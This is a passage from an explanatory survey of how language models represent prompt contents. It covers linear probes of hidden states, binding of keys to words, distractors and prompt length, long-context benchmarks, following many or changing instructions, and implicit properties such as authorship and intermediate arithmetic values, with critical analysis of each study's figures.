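A probe can also track the fact itself instead of its position. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024) did this in *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* with three sizes of the open model Llama 2. For each of 50 well-known facts, ChatGPT wrote 100 passages that supported the truth and 100 that supported a false alternative, such as the claim that the film director Mike Flanagan is a graphic designer. The model read one passage and then a question about the fact. A linear probe then had to tell from the hidden states over the question which kind of passage the model had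 read.

In the lower layers, the probe found this information mainly at the words that named the subject and the property, such as "Mike" and "occupation". In the upper layers, it found as much or even more at the other tokens. Ju and colleagues suggest that attention moves the information towards the tokens from which the model produces its answer.

To rule out stored knowledge, they then invented a password for "the president's laptop". They used four random passwords with 100 passages each, so a probe could gain at most 2 bits of usable information. They placed up to five unrelated passages after the relevant one. The table gives the usable information, in bits, in the last-token state of the 70-billion-parameter model, averaged over groups of five layers.

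| Unrelated passages | Layers 25–29 | Layers 35–39 | Layers 45–49 | Layers 55–59 | Layers 75–79 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1.08 | 1.83 | 1.70 | 0.95 |
| 1 | −0.15 | −0.11 | 1.78 | 1.91 | 0.60 |
| 3 | −0.44 | −0.53 | 1.88 | 1.58 | 0.61 |
| 5 | −0.15 | −0.44 | 1.65 | 1.76 | 0.43 |

In theory, usable information can't be negative, because a decoder can always ignore the hidden state. But a probe trained on only 320 passages can do worse on new ones than a guess made without the hidden state. The negative values therefore show that the probe failed in these layers, but not whether the information was missing or 320 passages were too few to find it.

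In layers 35–39, a single unrelated passage removed all the usable information, and further passages made little difference. In layers 45–49, most of the 2 bits were available no matter how many passages came in between. Ju and colleagues describe the loss as gradual forgetting, but the simplest explanation is that the password stayed in the hidden states over the original passage, and that the model retrieved it at the last token a few layers later when there was more text to search.

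This resembles the finding that models locate text in the middle of a prompt at later layers. But here the model's answers stayed close to 100% correct despite the delay. The model has 80 layers, so it may have had enough left to use the password after finding it.

### Competing words

Karim and colleagues made the search harder by adding wrong answers to the prompt. In their competing-keys task, the prompt assigns "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler after each, and asks for the first key's word. In their first-value task, it assigns three words in turn to the same key and asks for the first. Each stretch of filler was 128 to 2,048 tokens long. In the main experiments, the filler also repeated a wrong word 12 times at regular intervals.

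They divided the errors into two kinds, using a set of about 50 candidate words. If the token with the highest logit in the whole vocabulary is outside this set, such as a line break, the model has failed to answer in the right form. If it is a wrong candidate, the model has chosen the wrong value. Suppose the correct answer is "apple", and "banana" has a logit of 9, "apple" 7 and a line break 6. The model then answers "banana", a wrong value. If the line break had a logit of 10, the model would fail on form, though "banana" would still have a higher logit than "apple".

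| Model, competing keys | Filler tokens | Right answers | Wrong values as a share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 256 | 10.7% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 256 | 27.6% | 59.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 256 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,048 | 38.5% | 98.2% |

Karim and colleagues summarise these results as a range of 65–100%, which leaves out the 59.8% result. The 100% figure is based on only four errors, because Gemma got just 0.5% of 800 prompts wrong.

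The split also depends heavily on the filler. When the filler was one meaningless token repeated, only 20.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's errors at 256 tokens were wrong values, and at 1,024 tokens none were. The filler also affected accuracy at a fixed distance. With 128 tokens of filler, the model answered 99.9% of the competing-keys prompts correctly when the filler contained the scattered wrong word, but 3.0% when it was a single repeated token.

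Some answers had the wrong form even though the model preferred the right word. In a third task, the prompt assigned a word to only one key, and a wrong word appeared only in the filler. At 256 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 24.0% of the time, but it ranked the right word above all the other candidates 90.7% of the time. An experimenter with access to the logits could recover most of the correct answers it missed without a probe.

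Probes are more useful when the model chooses a wrong candidate. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on Qwen2.5-3B's last-token states to identify the right word, then tested it on prompts where the model had chosen a wrong value. In the competing-keys task with 256 tokens of filler, the probe was right 8.3% of the time near the middle of the network and 73.9% of the time at the last layer.

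| Task | Filler tokens | Right word ranks first among candidates | Probe right on wrong-value errors | Guess among assigned words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing keys | 256 | 25.5% | 73.9% | 50% |
| Competing keys | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% | 50% |
| First value | 256 | 7.4% | 35.4% | 33% |
| First value | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% | 33% |

They compare the probe's accuracy with a chance level of 2%, a random guess among the 50 candidate words. But each prompt assigns only two or three of these words to keys. Ravulapalli and Chadha used a stricter baseline, a random guess among the assigned words, and only the first result is clearly above it. The other results still show that the last-token state contains some information about which words were in the prompt, since a probe with no information would score about 2%.

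Even the 73.9% is weaker evidence of binding than it looks, because the question in the competing-keys task always asks about the first key and the filler repeats the wrong word many times. A probe could succeed by detecting both words and choosing the rarer one, without any information about which key each belonged to. Varying the key, as Ravulapalli and colleagues did, would rule this out if half the prompts asked about the second key. The result does show that in many of these prompts, the right word was readable from the state that produced the wrong one.

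The drop in the probe's accuracy from 73.9% to 39.0% means that longer filler also made the word itself harder to decode, at least for a linear probe that had to learn 50 words from about 400 training prompts. The filler therefore did more than separate the model's answer from the information it encoded.

### Does information decay with distance?

Karim and colleagues explain the effect of distance with their theorem about information passing through a chain of states. Here, each filler token is one step in the chain. Their clearest example is a "copy-or-noise" chain, which at each step copies the word with a fixed probability and otherwise replaces it with noise.

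This would fit a recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps a single state as its memory, but not a transformer, whose last token can attend directly to "KEY1 = [apple]". Distance can still matter in a transformer, because attention is spread over more text and may favour nearby text.

The accuracies don't follow the chain's pattern either. In one run, Qwen2.5-3B got 99.9% of competing-keys prompts right with 128 tokens of filler and 10.7% with 256. A chain that preserved the word 99.9% of the time over the shorter distance would preserve it 0.999², or 99.8%, of the time over twice the distance. The theorem allows a steeper fall, because it sets only an upper limit and the rate of loss may differ from step to step, so it doesn't explain why accuracy collapses at one length and not another.

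The logits give a better idea of what happens. The table shows accuracy in the competing-keys task and, in brackets, the right word's average logit minus that of the strongest wrong candidate. These figures come from a separate run, in which Qwen did somewhat better at 256 tokens.

| Filler tokens | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Gemma-2-2b-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 20.3% (−1.0) | 99.3% (+8.9) | 100% (+8.8) |
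| 512 | 0.8% (−5.8) | 99.3% | 100% (+7.7) |
| 1,024 | 0.0% (−9.9) | 45.5% (0.0) | 99.8% (+6.6) |
| 2,048 | – | 0.0% (−3.8) | – |

Gemma's accuracy hardly changed, but its lead shrank. A lead of 8.8 makes the right word about 6,600 times as probable as the strongest wrong one, and a lead of 6.6 makes it about 700 times as probable. In the other two models, the lead fell below zero. The software always picks the most probable token, so most answers change from right to wrong when the lead is around zero. This makes a fairly steady decline in the logits look like a sudden collapse in accuracy.

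Within each model, each doubling of the filler lowered the lead by roughly the same amount, about 1 for Gemma and 4 to 5 for Qwen and Llama. This suggests that an extra token matters less when the prompt is already long. If every extra token had cut the right word's odds by the same factor, each doubling would have lowered the lead by twice as much as the one before. The pattern is only rough, because each model was tested at just three or four lengths.

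A simplified attention head shows how longer prompts and competing words can together reduce attention to the right word. Suppose the right word's token has an attention score 7 higher than an ordinary filler token. Softmax gives it e⁷, or about 1,100, times the weight. It receives 81% of the head's attention among 256 filler tokens and 35% among 2,048. Now add 12 copies of a wrong word, each with a score 6 higher than the filler. With 256 filler tokens, the copies together receive 78% of the attention and the right word 18%. In this example, the copies receive more attention than the right word by the same ratio at any length, so the shrinking lead in real models needs a further cause, such as a preference for recent text.

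Karim and colleagues' own interventions fit this account better than the chain. They paired prompts that had the same keys, words and positions but different filler. In one prompt the filler was random, and the model tended to answer correctly. In the other, the filler contained the repeated wrong word. Distance was equal within each pair, so it can't explain the difference in answers. They then copied the output of single components from the run with random filler into the other run. In Gemma-2-2b-it, copying the attention output of the last of its 26 layers restored 36% of the right word's lost lead over its competitor. Attention can therefore add support for the right word even in the last layer, which would be explained by that layer attending directly to the earlier text.

 

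The probe's scores fall more smoothly than the model's accuracy. In the competing-keys task, Karim and colleagues convert the scores to 2.32 nats at 256 tokens and 0.87 at 512. Starting from log 50, or 3.91 nats, a constant proportional loss would leave 1.38 at 512. In the first-value task, the scores convert to 0.75 and 0.13 nats, and a constant proportional loss would leave 0.14 at 512. Two lengths are too few to establish a curve. The scores also measure only what a linear probe can use. The theorem concerns mutual information, which need not fall if every prompt has its own last-token state.

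Restating the right pair near the question usually restored accuracy, as the chain model predicts. But restating it would also help if the problem were competition, because it adds more recent copies of the right word.

### Much longer prompts and stronger models

The strongest models of late 2026 accept prompts hundreds of times longer than these. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, takes up to a million tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. But a model that accepts a long input may not use it well, as Mai and Attia (2025) point out in *HELM Long Context*, and earlier long-context models failed even to find one planted sentence.

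OpenAI's MRCR test is harder than that. It hides eight near-identical requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the reply to one of them. Küstür (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra güvenlik testinde yüzde 100 yaptı, OpenAI yeni bir eşiği aştı*, reports these scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI announced in September, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
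|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 96.3% |

Longer prompts still lower performance more when the task takes several steps. GraphWalks fills the prompt with a long list of links between points. In one version, the model names the points that link directly to a given point, and in another it follows links outwards over several steps. Agentpedia reports results for Anthropic's Mythos 5 as F1 scores, which penalise both missing and wrong points and have a maximum of 100. On the version with several steps, Mythos 5's score fell from 91.1 with 256,000 tokens to 79.4 with a million. On direct links, it scored 97.5 with a million tokens.

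None of the probing experiments on distance tested conditions close to these. Karim and colleagues used models with 2 to 3 billion parameters for their probes and error counts, and stretches of filler no longer than 2,048 tokens. Lu and colleagues used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and Ju and colleagues' largest model dates from 2023. Kramár and colleagues did probe Gemini 2.5 Flash on prompts of more than 900,000 tokens, but they were looking for harmful requests, not the answer to a question. When GPT-6 Astra or Mythos 5 makes a mistake on a very long prompt, outside researchers can't check whether the right answer had reached the model's hidden state at the last token, because the companies don't release hidden states.

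## What happens when a prompt holds more facts or more instructions?

Adding pairs to the baker prompt makes it longer and also gives the model more links between keys and words to keep apart. Even if a model had stored every key and every word, it could not answer the question without knowing which word went with the baker.

### How a model links a key to its word

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied prompts that place Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, followed by a question about one person's city. They proposed that the model gives both halves of a pair a matching label, which they call a binding ID. To answer, it looks for the country whose label matches the person's. The label is a list of numbers added to the hidden state:

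hidden state of an item in pair k = part for the item + label for pair k

If this is right, steering should be able to swap the labels. Feng and Steinhardt used 500 samples to estimate the difference between the first and second labels, then added it to the first item's hidden state and subtracted it from the second's. The table shows how often LLaMA-30B still answered according to the original text.

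| Labels swapped | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| People only | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |
| Both, using random directions instead | 97% | 100% |

Swapping the labels on one side made the model give the other person's city almost every time, and swapping both sides restored the match. The model therefore uses these labels when it answers. The labels also carried over between tasks. In prompts with three pairs, labels taken from a task about fruit gave 80% accuracy on the capitals task, compared with 88% for the task's own labels and 31% for random directions.

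When Feng and Steinhardt moved two labels close together, accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance for two pairs. This could lead to errors in long lists, where the model has many labels to tell apart, but Feng and Steinhardt tested only two or three pairs. They also found one question-answering task in which the model linked items in a different way.

### From three pairs to twenty

Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of 3 to 20 groups on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wanted to know what the last-token state contains just before the model retrieves the answer. It might hold the pair's place in the list, the key, or a pointer to the answer word. In an ordinary prompt all of these lead to the same word, so they ran each model on two prompts and copied the last-token state from the second run into the first. Here is their design with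 the keys and words of the baker prompt:

| | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | clerk: paint | pilot: paint |
| Pair 2 | pilot: carry | clerk: measure |
| Pair 3 | baker: measure | baker: carry |
| Pair 4 | guard: fold | guard: fold |
| Question about | guard | clerk |

Without the copying, the model answers the first prompt with "fold". With it, the model answers "carry" if the state encodes "second pair", "paint" if it encodes "clerk", and "measure" if it points to the word "measure" itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms.

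The pointer is useful when a question gives the task and asks for the person, as in "Who has the task 'measure'?" The hidden state at "baker" can't contain "measure", which comes later, so the model can't find the baker by searching for that word. The state at "measure" carries a pointer back to "baker", but the pointer is not yet the answer. When the word it pointed to was missing from the first prompt, copying the pointer did not make the model produce that word, but copying the state from one layer later did.

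With 20 groups, the models relied mostly on position for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, position explained only about 20% of the answers after copying. Many other answers followed the key or the pointer, and most of the rest came from groups near the copied position. These prompts deliberately set the signals against each other, so the 20% does not measure the models' accuracy.

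Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe the combined effect with a formula for the score of the word in group i:

scoreᵢ = w_pos × N(i; P, σ²) + w_key × [i = K] + w_ptr × [i = R]

The position, the key and the pointer indicate groups P, K and R respectively, and the w's are weights. A square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. N is a bell curve of width σ centred on P, so position also gives some support to neighbouring groups.

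If the baker is third in a list of three pairs, and we use invented values of 10 for w_pos and 0.5 for σ, position alone gives "measure" a score of 7.98, the pilot's word 1.08 and the clerk's word almost 0. Softmax turns these scores into a probability of 99.9% for "measure", so the model hardly needs another signal.

With the baker tenth in a list of 20 and σ increased to 3, position alone gives "measure" a probability of only 10%, and the words just before and after it get 9.5% each. If the key adds 5 to the score of "measure", its probability rises to 94%. The model can still answer correctly, but it now depends on the key. If that signal weakens, the model will tend to pick a word from a nearby pair.

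The formula, fitted to Gemma 2 2B, matched the model's average probabilities with a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means identical. A version with only a sharp position signal scored 0.44, worse than a uniform guess at 0.50. The key mattered most when the answer was the last item in its group, as "measure" is. In that case, removing the key lowered the similarity from 0.94 to 0.75, while removing the pointer lowered it only to 0.92. Because the formula was fitted to averages over many prompts, these figures don't show how well it predicts a single answer.

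A list of 20 pairs is also longer than a list of three, so length might explain the difference. But when Gur-Arieh and colleagues put filler sentences between the groups, the pattern hardly changed, even with ten times as many tokens. The key signal weakened and the position signal blurred further only when they added much more filler.

They also trained linear probes to predict a group's position from the hidden states. The probes' accuracy fell as the list grew from 5 groups to 20. Chance accuracy also falls, from 20% to 5%, which could explain part of the drop, but most of the confusion was among the middle groups. A probe for position, like the one Lu and colleagues used on long prompts, can therefore fail in the middle of a list even though the model finds the right word by its key.

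### Twelve rules at once

When a prompt holds several instructions, all of them apply, so the model doesn't have to pick one from a list. The four studies of instructions below score only the model's output, whereas Feng and Steinhardt, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues, changed hidden states. If a prompt says "Answer in capital letters" and the model writes "measure", it has failed to follow the instruction, but a probe might still find the instruction in the last-token state.

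In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) asked 15 models to write short texts under 1 to 12 rules. The rules came from a pool of 36 types, such as "exactly 3 paragraphs" or "include the word 'solar'", and a program checked whether the text followed each one. Other checks filtered out combinations of rules that no text could satisfy.

With a single rule, the models succeeded 70.7% of the time on average. With eight, they followed each individual rule 40.7% of the time but all eight together only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, and its rate of following every rule first fell below 50% at seven rules. Claude 4.7 Opus fell below 50% at six rules, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Some of the low scores reflect the test's settings. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when its output limit was raised from 4,096 to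 16,384 tokens, because at the lower limit its reasoning had used up the space for the answer.

The rules differed widely in how well they survived:

| Rule | Success alone | Average over 1–12 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Write an exact number of sentences | 100% | 54% |
| Start sentences in alphabetical order | 91% | 44% |
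| Write an exact number of paragraphs | 100% | 40% |
| Start each sentence with the last word of the one before | 86% | 30% |

As a prompt adds rules, those about counts and order tend to fail first, because the model has to keep track of what it has written. Simple yes-or-no rules last longest. Each added rule lowered success on structural and ordering rules about twice as much as on rules about particular words and letters, relative to each rule's success rate when it was the only one. One exception is a ban on a letter, which applies to every word but kept 95% of its single-rule success rate when there were eight or more rules. Models that broke the ban usually did so in the first fifth of the text.

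Vasileva also gave partial credit for near misses, such as 48 words when the rule asked for 50. For the rule that no word may appear twice, the average partial score was 78.6%, but only 28.4% of texts passed. Most words in a short text are different anyway, so a model that ignored the rule would get a high partial score. The average therefore doesn't show whether the models registered the rule and failed to carry it out.

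### What independence predicts

If a model follows each of n instructions independently with probability p, it follows all of them with probability pⁿ. For p = 0.9, that is 81% with two instructions, 43% with eight and 28% with twelve. The chance of following every instruction can therefore fall steeply even if the instructions don't interfere with each other.

The table applies this calculation to Vasileva's results.

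| | 1 rule | 8 rules | 12 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success per rule | 70.7% | 40.7% | 29.2% |
| All followed, from the overall average | 70.7% | 0.08% | 0.00004% |
| All followed, from each model's own average | 70.7% | 1.5% | 0.004% |
| All followed, measured | 70.7% | 5.7% | 1.4% |

Using the average per-rule rate across all models gives far too low a prediction of how often they follow every rule, partly because the average hides the differences between models. With eight rules, GPT-5.5 followed each one 80.2% of the time, which predicts that it would follow all eight 17% of the time (0.802⁸), while the predictions for most of the other models are close to zero. But the prediction is still too low when it uses each model's own rate. With six rules, GPT-5.5 followed each one 85.8% of the time, which predicts 40% for all six, but it followed all six at least 50% of the time.

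Failures also tend to occur in the same prompts. Suppose a model refuses half of all prompts, breaking every rule in them, and follows each rule 81.4% of the time in the other half. It follows each rule 40.7% of the time overall, but follows all eight 9.6% of the time. Such a refusal rate is plausible, since GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro refused about half of the satisfiable prompts that they failed. Some prompts also have easier rules than others, and a text with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that depends on that number.

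Vasileva describes the failures as nearly independent because the average correlation between two rules was only 0.067. But even a correlation this small has a large effect across eight rules. In a simple model where every pair has this correlation (a beta-binomial distribution), the chance of following all eight is about 0.5%, compared with 0.08% if failures were independent.

Independence among the rules also doesn't explain why p, the success rate per rule, falls. If adding a rule had no effect on the others, p would stay at about 71%, but each added rule lowered it by about 8% of its previous value. The success rate for the full set therefore falls both because the model has more chances to fail and because it gets worse at following each rule.

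### Do instructions get in each other's way?

In *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025) tested five open models on 538 questions combined with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 instructions from 26 types. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, followed 88% of the instructions when given two and 66% when given ten. The weakest, Mixtral 8x7B, fell from 56% to 39%. The researchers suggest that conflict between instructions explains part of the decline. They don't report how often a model followed all ten, but if Llama followed each instruction independently of the others, it would follow all ten about 1.6% of the time (0.66¹⁰).

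They had excluded outright contradictions, but soft conflicts remained, such as between an instruction to write at least 300 words and one not to repeat any word. To measure these conflicts, they gave the model each pair of instructions separately and counted how often it broke at least one of the two. A prompt's conflict score is the sum of these counts over all ordered pairs of its instructions, divided by the number of instructions.

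| Instructions | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average conflict score | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 1.59 | 2.03 |
| Score divided by n − 1 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

Elder and colleagues take the rising score as a sign of growing conflict, but the second row shows that the average pair of instructions stays equally hard. The score rises because each of n instructions has n − 1 others that it could conflict with, and that number grows with the list.

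The score may reflect only how hard the individual instructions are, rather than any conflict between them, since a pair also fails if one of its instructions is hard by itself. If the score is a share of responses, about 23% of pairs fail. A model that follows each instruction 88% of the time, independently of the other, would fail just as often, because 1 − 0.88² is about 0.23. To separate conflict from difficulty, we would need the success rate of each instruction alone.

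Among prompts with the same number of instructions, those with higher conflict scores tended to have lower success rates. The correlation was −0.79 with two instructions and −0.37 with ten. A strong correlation is expected with two instructions because the pair test is then almost the same as the task itself.

When instructions contradict each other, models are more likely to follow some than others. Vasileva included prompts with contradictory rules, such as a ban on the letter "e" and a requirement to use the word "telephone". On these prompts, the models used the required word 73% of the time and never followed the ban.

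Neither study found consistently worse performance on instructions in the middle of the list, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues did find this for pairs in the middle. The results may differ because the model doesn't have to pick out one instruction by its position.

Models can sometimes follow an instruction that they broke in their first draft. When Elder and colleagues had Llama rewrite its answer five times and used a model to choose the best version, Llama's success rate with ten instructions rose from 66% to 70%. It reached 75% when a program chose perfectly. With two instructions, the largest gain was 7 points, for Mixtral 8x22B.

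### Instructions that change during a conversation

Users add, replace and withdraw instructions during a conversation. *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each, with instructions taken from real conversations. Another model judged whether each reply followed every instruction in force at that point. In a test against known answers, the judge agreed with them about 94% of the time.

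| Instructions | Average fall in success from turn 1 to turn 50 |
|---|---|
| One, fixed | 26 points |
| Three, fixed | 38 points |
| One, with two more added later | 63 points |
| Random additions and replacements | 27 points |

The 63 points include the effect of going from one instruction to three, so they aren't directly comparable with the 38. But after the third instruction was added, success was also lower than in conversations that started with three, so instructions seem harder to follow when they build up gradually than when the same number are given at once.

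When a new instruction replaced the old one, success returned to about its first-turn level and then fell again, often faster than before. In the conversations with random changes, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost 9 points and most others ended below 60%, even though the user had stated every current instruction within the previous 15 turns.

To follow a conversation in which the user's instructions change, a model must track which ones still apply. *When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) gives every instruction a status, such as active, superseded or revoked. If the user asks for answers in Chinese and later for English "from now on", the first instruction is superseded. A model can then make a mistake by breaking an active instruction or by continuing to follow one that has ended.

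Yang simulated 30-turn dialogues with such changes and used about 12,900 turns from them to train three Qwen3 models. The models learned to write down the current status of every instruction before answering, and a reward scored both this record and the answer. On SEQUOR conversations, the share of replies that followed every instruction changed as follows over 30 turns:

| Model size | Fall before training | Fall after training |
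|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 17.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 8 billion | 15.9 points | 3.0 points |
| 32 billion | 32.5 points | 3.0 points |

These were the conversations with three fixed instructions, so the result shows that the trained models kept following old instructions, but not that they handled changes better. It also doesn't show how much of the gain came from writing down the statuses, since the training also rewarded good answers. But the original models could follow the instructions early on, so much of their later decline did not come from a lack of ability.

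The other mistake, following an instruction that has ended, is harder to detect from the output. If a user withdraws "do not use the first person", an answer without "I" might mean that the model is still obeying, or just that it had no reason to use the word. Yang excluded such prohibitions, which made up 37.8% of all ended instructions in the training dialogues, when counting these mistakes. A probe could test whether the withdrawn rule is still decodable, but testing whether it still affects the answer would require a steering experiment.

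## Can a model represent what a prompt implies but does not state?

The bindings, passwords and instructions in the experiments so far were all stated in the prompt. A prompt can also imply things it doesn't state. A page of a novel contains clues to its author, two phrases in a speech may mirror each other, a list of numbers has an average, and a question largely determines how long its answer will be. If a probe can decode such a property, the model may have computed it while processing the prompt. But the probe may instead be using a simpler clue in the text, such as prompt length in Di Cicco's experiment.

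### Telling novels apart

Sarfati, Moller and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a prompt?*, cut novels into excerpts of up to 128 tokens, which could end anywhere, even mid-word. They ran each excerpt through Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with 16 layers, and trained linear probes on the last-token states to tell excerpts of George Eliot's *Silas Marner* from excerpts of Virginia Woolf's *Mrs Dalloway*. In the deeper layers, the probes were right more than 90% of the time on the longer excerpts. They did much worse on very short excerpts and in the earliest layers.

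A longer prompt makes a novel's author easier to decode, because every extra phrase is further evidence of who wrote it. The baker's task, by contrast, is stated in one place, so extra text can only make it harder to decode.

A more flexible probe then chose among 13 novels by seven authors and was right 75% of the time, compared with 8% for a random guess. When it was wrong, it usually picked another book by the same author. For Jane Austen, the rate of confusion was 37.5% among her own novels and 1.5% with other authors' novels. Sarfati and colleagues take this as a sign that the hidden states encode style.

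Subject matter could produce the same pattern. Austen's three novels are all about courtship in the English countryside. The rates were only 6.6% and 2.1% for Herman Melville's two novels, which are about a whaling voyage and a troubled family on land. To rule this out, the researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 write fiction in a 19th-century style on the same six topics. Linear probes could still distinguish the two models' texts, so topic can't be the only clue.

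Word choice is harder to rule out. When Sarfati and colleagues shuffled all the tokens in the Eliot and Woolf excerpts, probes still told the two writers apart 97% of the time. A program that only counts words might do as well, but they didn't compare their probes with one. A probe trained to separate Gustave Flaubert from Victor Hugo in French was about as accurate on English translations of the same novels, at around 80%. It can't have relied on French words alone, but it could have used characters' names and subject matter, which translation preserves.

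Hicke and Mimno (2025) did test word-counting programs in *Looking for the inner music*. They trained models to name the author of sentences of 20 to 50 words, taken from 81 novels by 27 authors. This training changes the model's weights, so it isn't probing. The word-counting programs beat chance, but the largest models did better, with more than 50% right. On novels left out of training, these models were right roughly 24% of the time, about 6.5 times as often as chance. Every method did worse on those novels, so part of what looks like an author's style is specific to a single book. Sarfati and colleagues tested their probes on new excerpts from the same novels they had trained them on, so their scores would probably also fall on new novels.

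The two studies seem to disagree about word order, possibly because they tested it differently. Hicke and Mimno, who found it very important, scrambled only the test sentences, after the models had learned from normal ones. Sarfati and colleagues refitted their probes on the scrambled text, so the probes could learn to use whatever clues remained.

### Parallels between passages

A relation between two passages is harder to detect than a text's general style, because the model has to compare the passages. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tests two such relations. The rhetorical parallels are phrases that mirror each other, such as "strength might be weakened" and "health might be wounded", which an expert marked in 80 Latin sermons by Augustine. The narrative parallels come from 872 short stories that illustrate proverbs. Two stories count as parallel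 if they illustrate the same proverb, even if their characters and settings have nothing in common.

In both tasks, the probe or the model received one passage and ranked a set of candidates by how parallel they were to it. The score, mean average precision, is higher when the right candidates are nearer the top. If two candidates are right and they rank first and fourth, the score is the average of 1/1 and 2/4, or 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1.

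| Method | Rhetorical parallels | Narrative parallels |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama's hidden states | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| Llama, prompted | 0.17–0.18 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.91 | 0.82 |

McGovern and colleagues conclude that the Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) encode rhetorical structure that they can't use when prompted, but a baseline in the same paper undermines this conclusion. Parallel phrases usually stand close together in a sermon, and ranking the candidates by distance alone scored 0.98. Adding the hidden states made no difference.

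The probe could have used distance indirectly. The researchers ran the model on the whole sermon before extracting the hidden states for each phrase, so these states could reflect the phrase's position. In the prompts, they shuffled the candidates to remove this clue, so the probe may have solved an easier task than the prompted models. The scores of GPT-5.2 and Claude are better evidence that a language model can recognise such parallels.

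The prompted Llama models did no better than chance. If one candidate in 20 is right, a random ranking scores 0.18 on average. In pairs of one right and one wrong candidate, Llama ranked the right one higher only 47–48% of the time. The models may have failed to recognise the parallels or been unable to follow a prompt that asked for 20 separate scores.

On narrative parallels, the prompted Llama models preferred the right candidate in only 45–49% of pairs. Their score of 0.35 matches that of a random ranking of 20 candidates with five right ones, so the improvement over 0.18 may only mean that more candidates were right. Training hardly helped the probes, since a simple measure of similarity between two stories' hidden states scored 0.32. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that these small models represent the shared meaning of two stories.

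### Features of an optimisation problem

A quantity has an indisputable correct value, and an experimenter can control how much calculation is needed to find it. In *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025) used four classic problems, such as packing items into bins and colouring the points of a network so that linked points have different colours. They gave five open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters the data for 1,341 instances of these problems and asked for one feature of an instance at a time.

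| Work needed | Examples |
|---|---|
| None, the text states the value | Number of points, number of links |
| Little, such as finding an extreme | Weight of the heaviest item |
| More, such as an average or a ratio | Average weight, density of a network |

An answer counted as right if it was within 1% of the true value. The models reliably found stated values but did much worse when they had to calculate. Larger models did clearly better on the middle group but only slightly better on the last. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made the 3-billion-parameter model worse and the 70-billion-parameter model better on all three groups. On the hardest features, OpenAI's two open models often declined to give a value.

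For the probes, Da Ros and colleagues ran the models on the data without a question and trained regressors on the final layer's hidden states. The probes recovered some information that was missing from the models' answers. The gap between the probes and the answers was smaller in larger models but never closed. The hidden states also helped predict which algorithm would best solve a given problem, about as well as features designed by experts.

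The models probably did not calculate the average or the density, since no question asked for them. Da Ros and colleagues warn that the probes may have used other clues that correlate with the features. In one of their examples, the first line of a network's description gives 100 points and 1,902 links. The network's density is 2 × 1,902 / (100 × 99), or 0.38, and its average number of links per point is 2 × 1,902 / 100, or 38.04. Both features belong to the hardest group, but both follow from those two numbers. A probe could decode the numbers and learn to calculate both features itself, at least approximately.

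The length of the text provides more information, because every link adds a line. A convincing test would compare the probe with a regressor that receives only the stated numbers and the length of the prompt. The result would suggest that the model had done some of the calculation only if the probe outperformed that regressor.

### The steps between question and answer

If a model calculates a result in several steps without writing them down, a probe might find the intermediate values. Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, tested this with problems such as:

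> E=8;
> D=E-5;
> C=D+2;
> B=C+5;
> A=B-1;

The model had to give the value of A immediately. The answer is 9, and the intermediate values are 3, 5 and 10. All values lay between 0 and 19, so a random guess is right 5% of the time. For each layer, Yu trained linear probes on the last-token states of 1,600 problems to predict each of the five values, and tested them on 400 more.

In Qwen2.5-72B, the probes could decode the first value, 8 in the example, and the final answer in the later layers. They could hardly decode the intermediate values when there was more than one. Yet the model answered 65.2% of the five-step problems correctly. Yu suspects that the model relies on experience to guess the answer rather than working through the steps.

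There are two other explanations. The model could add up 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1 directly, without calculating the values of D, C or B. Or it could calculate these values at earlier tokens. The prompt up to the end of the line "C=D+2;" is enough to work out that C is 5, so the hidden states there could already store this result. At the final token, the model would then only have to retrieve the value of B and subtract 1. Yu probed only the final token, so the intermediate values may have been stored at earlier ones.

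Changing the order of the lines helps separate these explanations. The table gives the share of correct answers with the lines in their original order and in reverse. It also includes a version of Mistral 7B trained to reason without writing out its steps.

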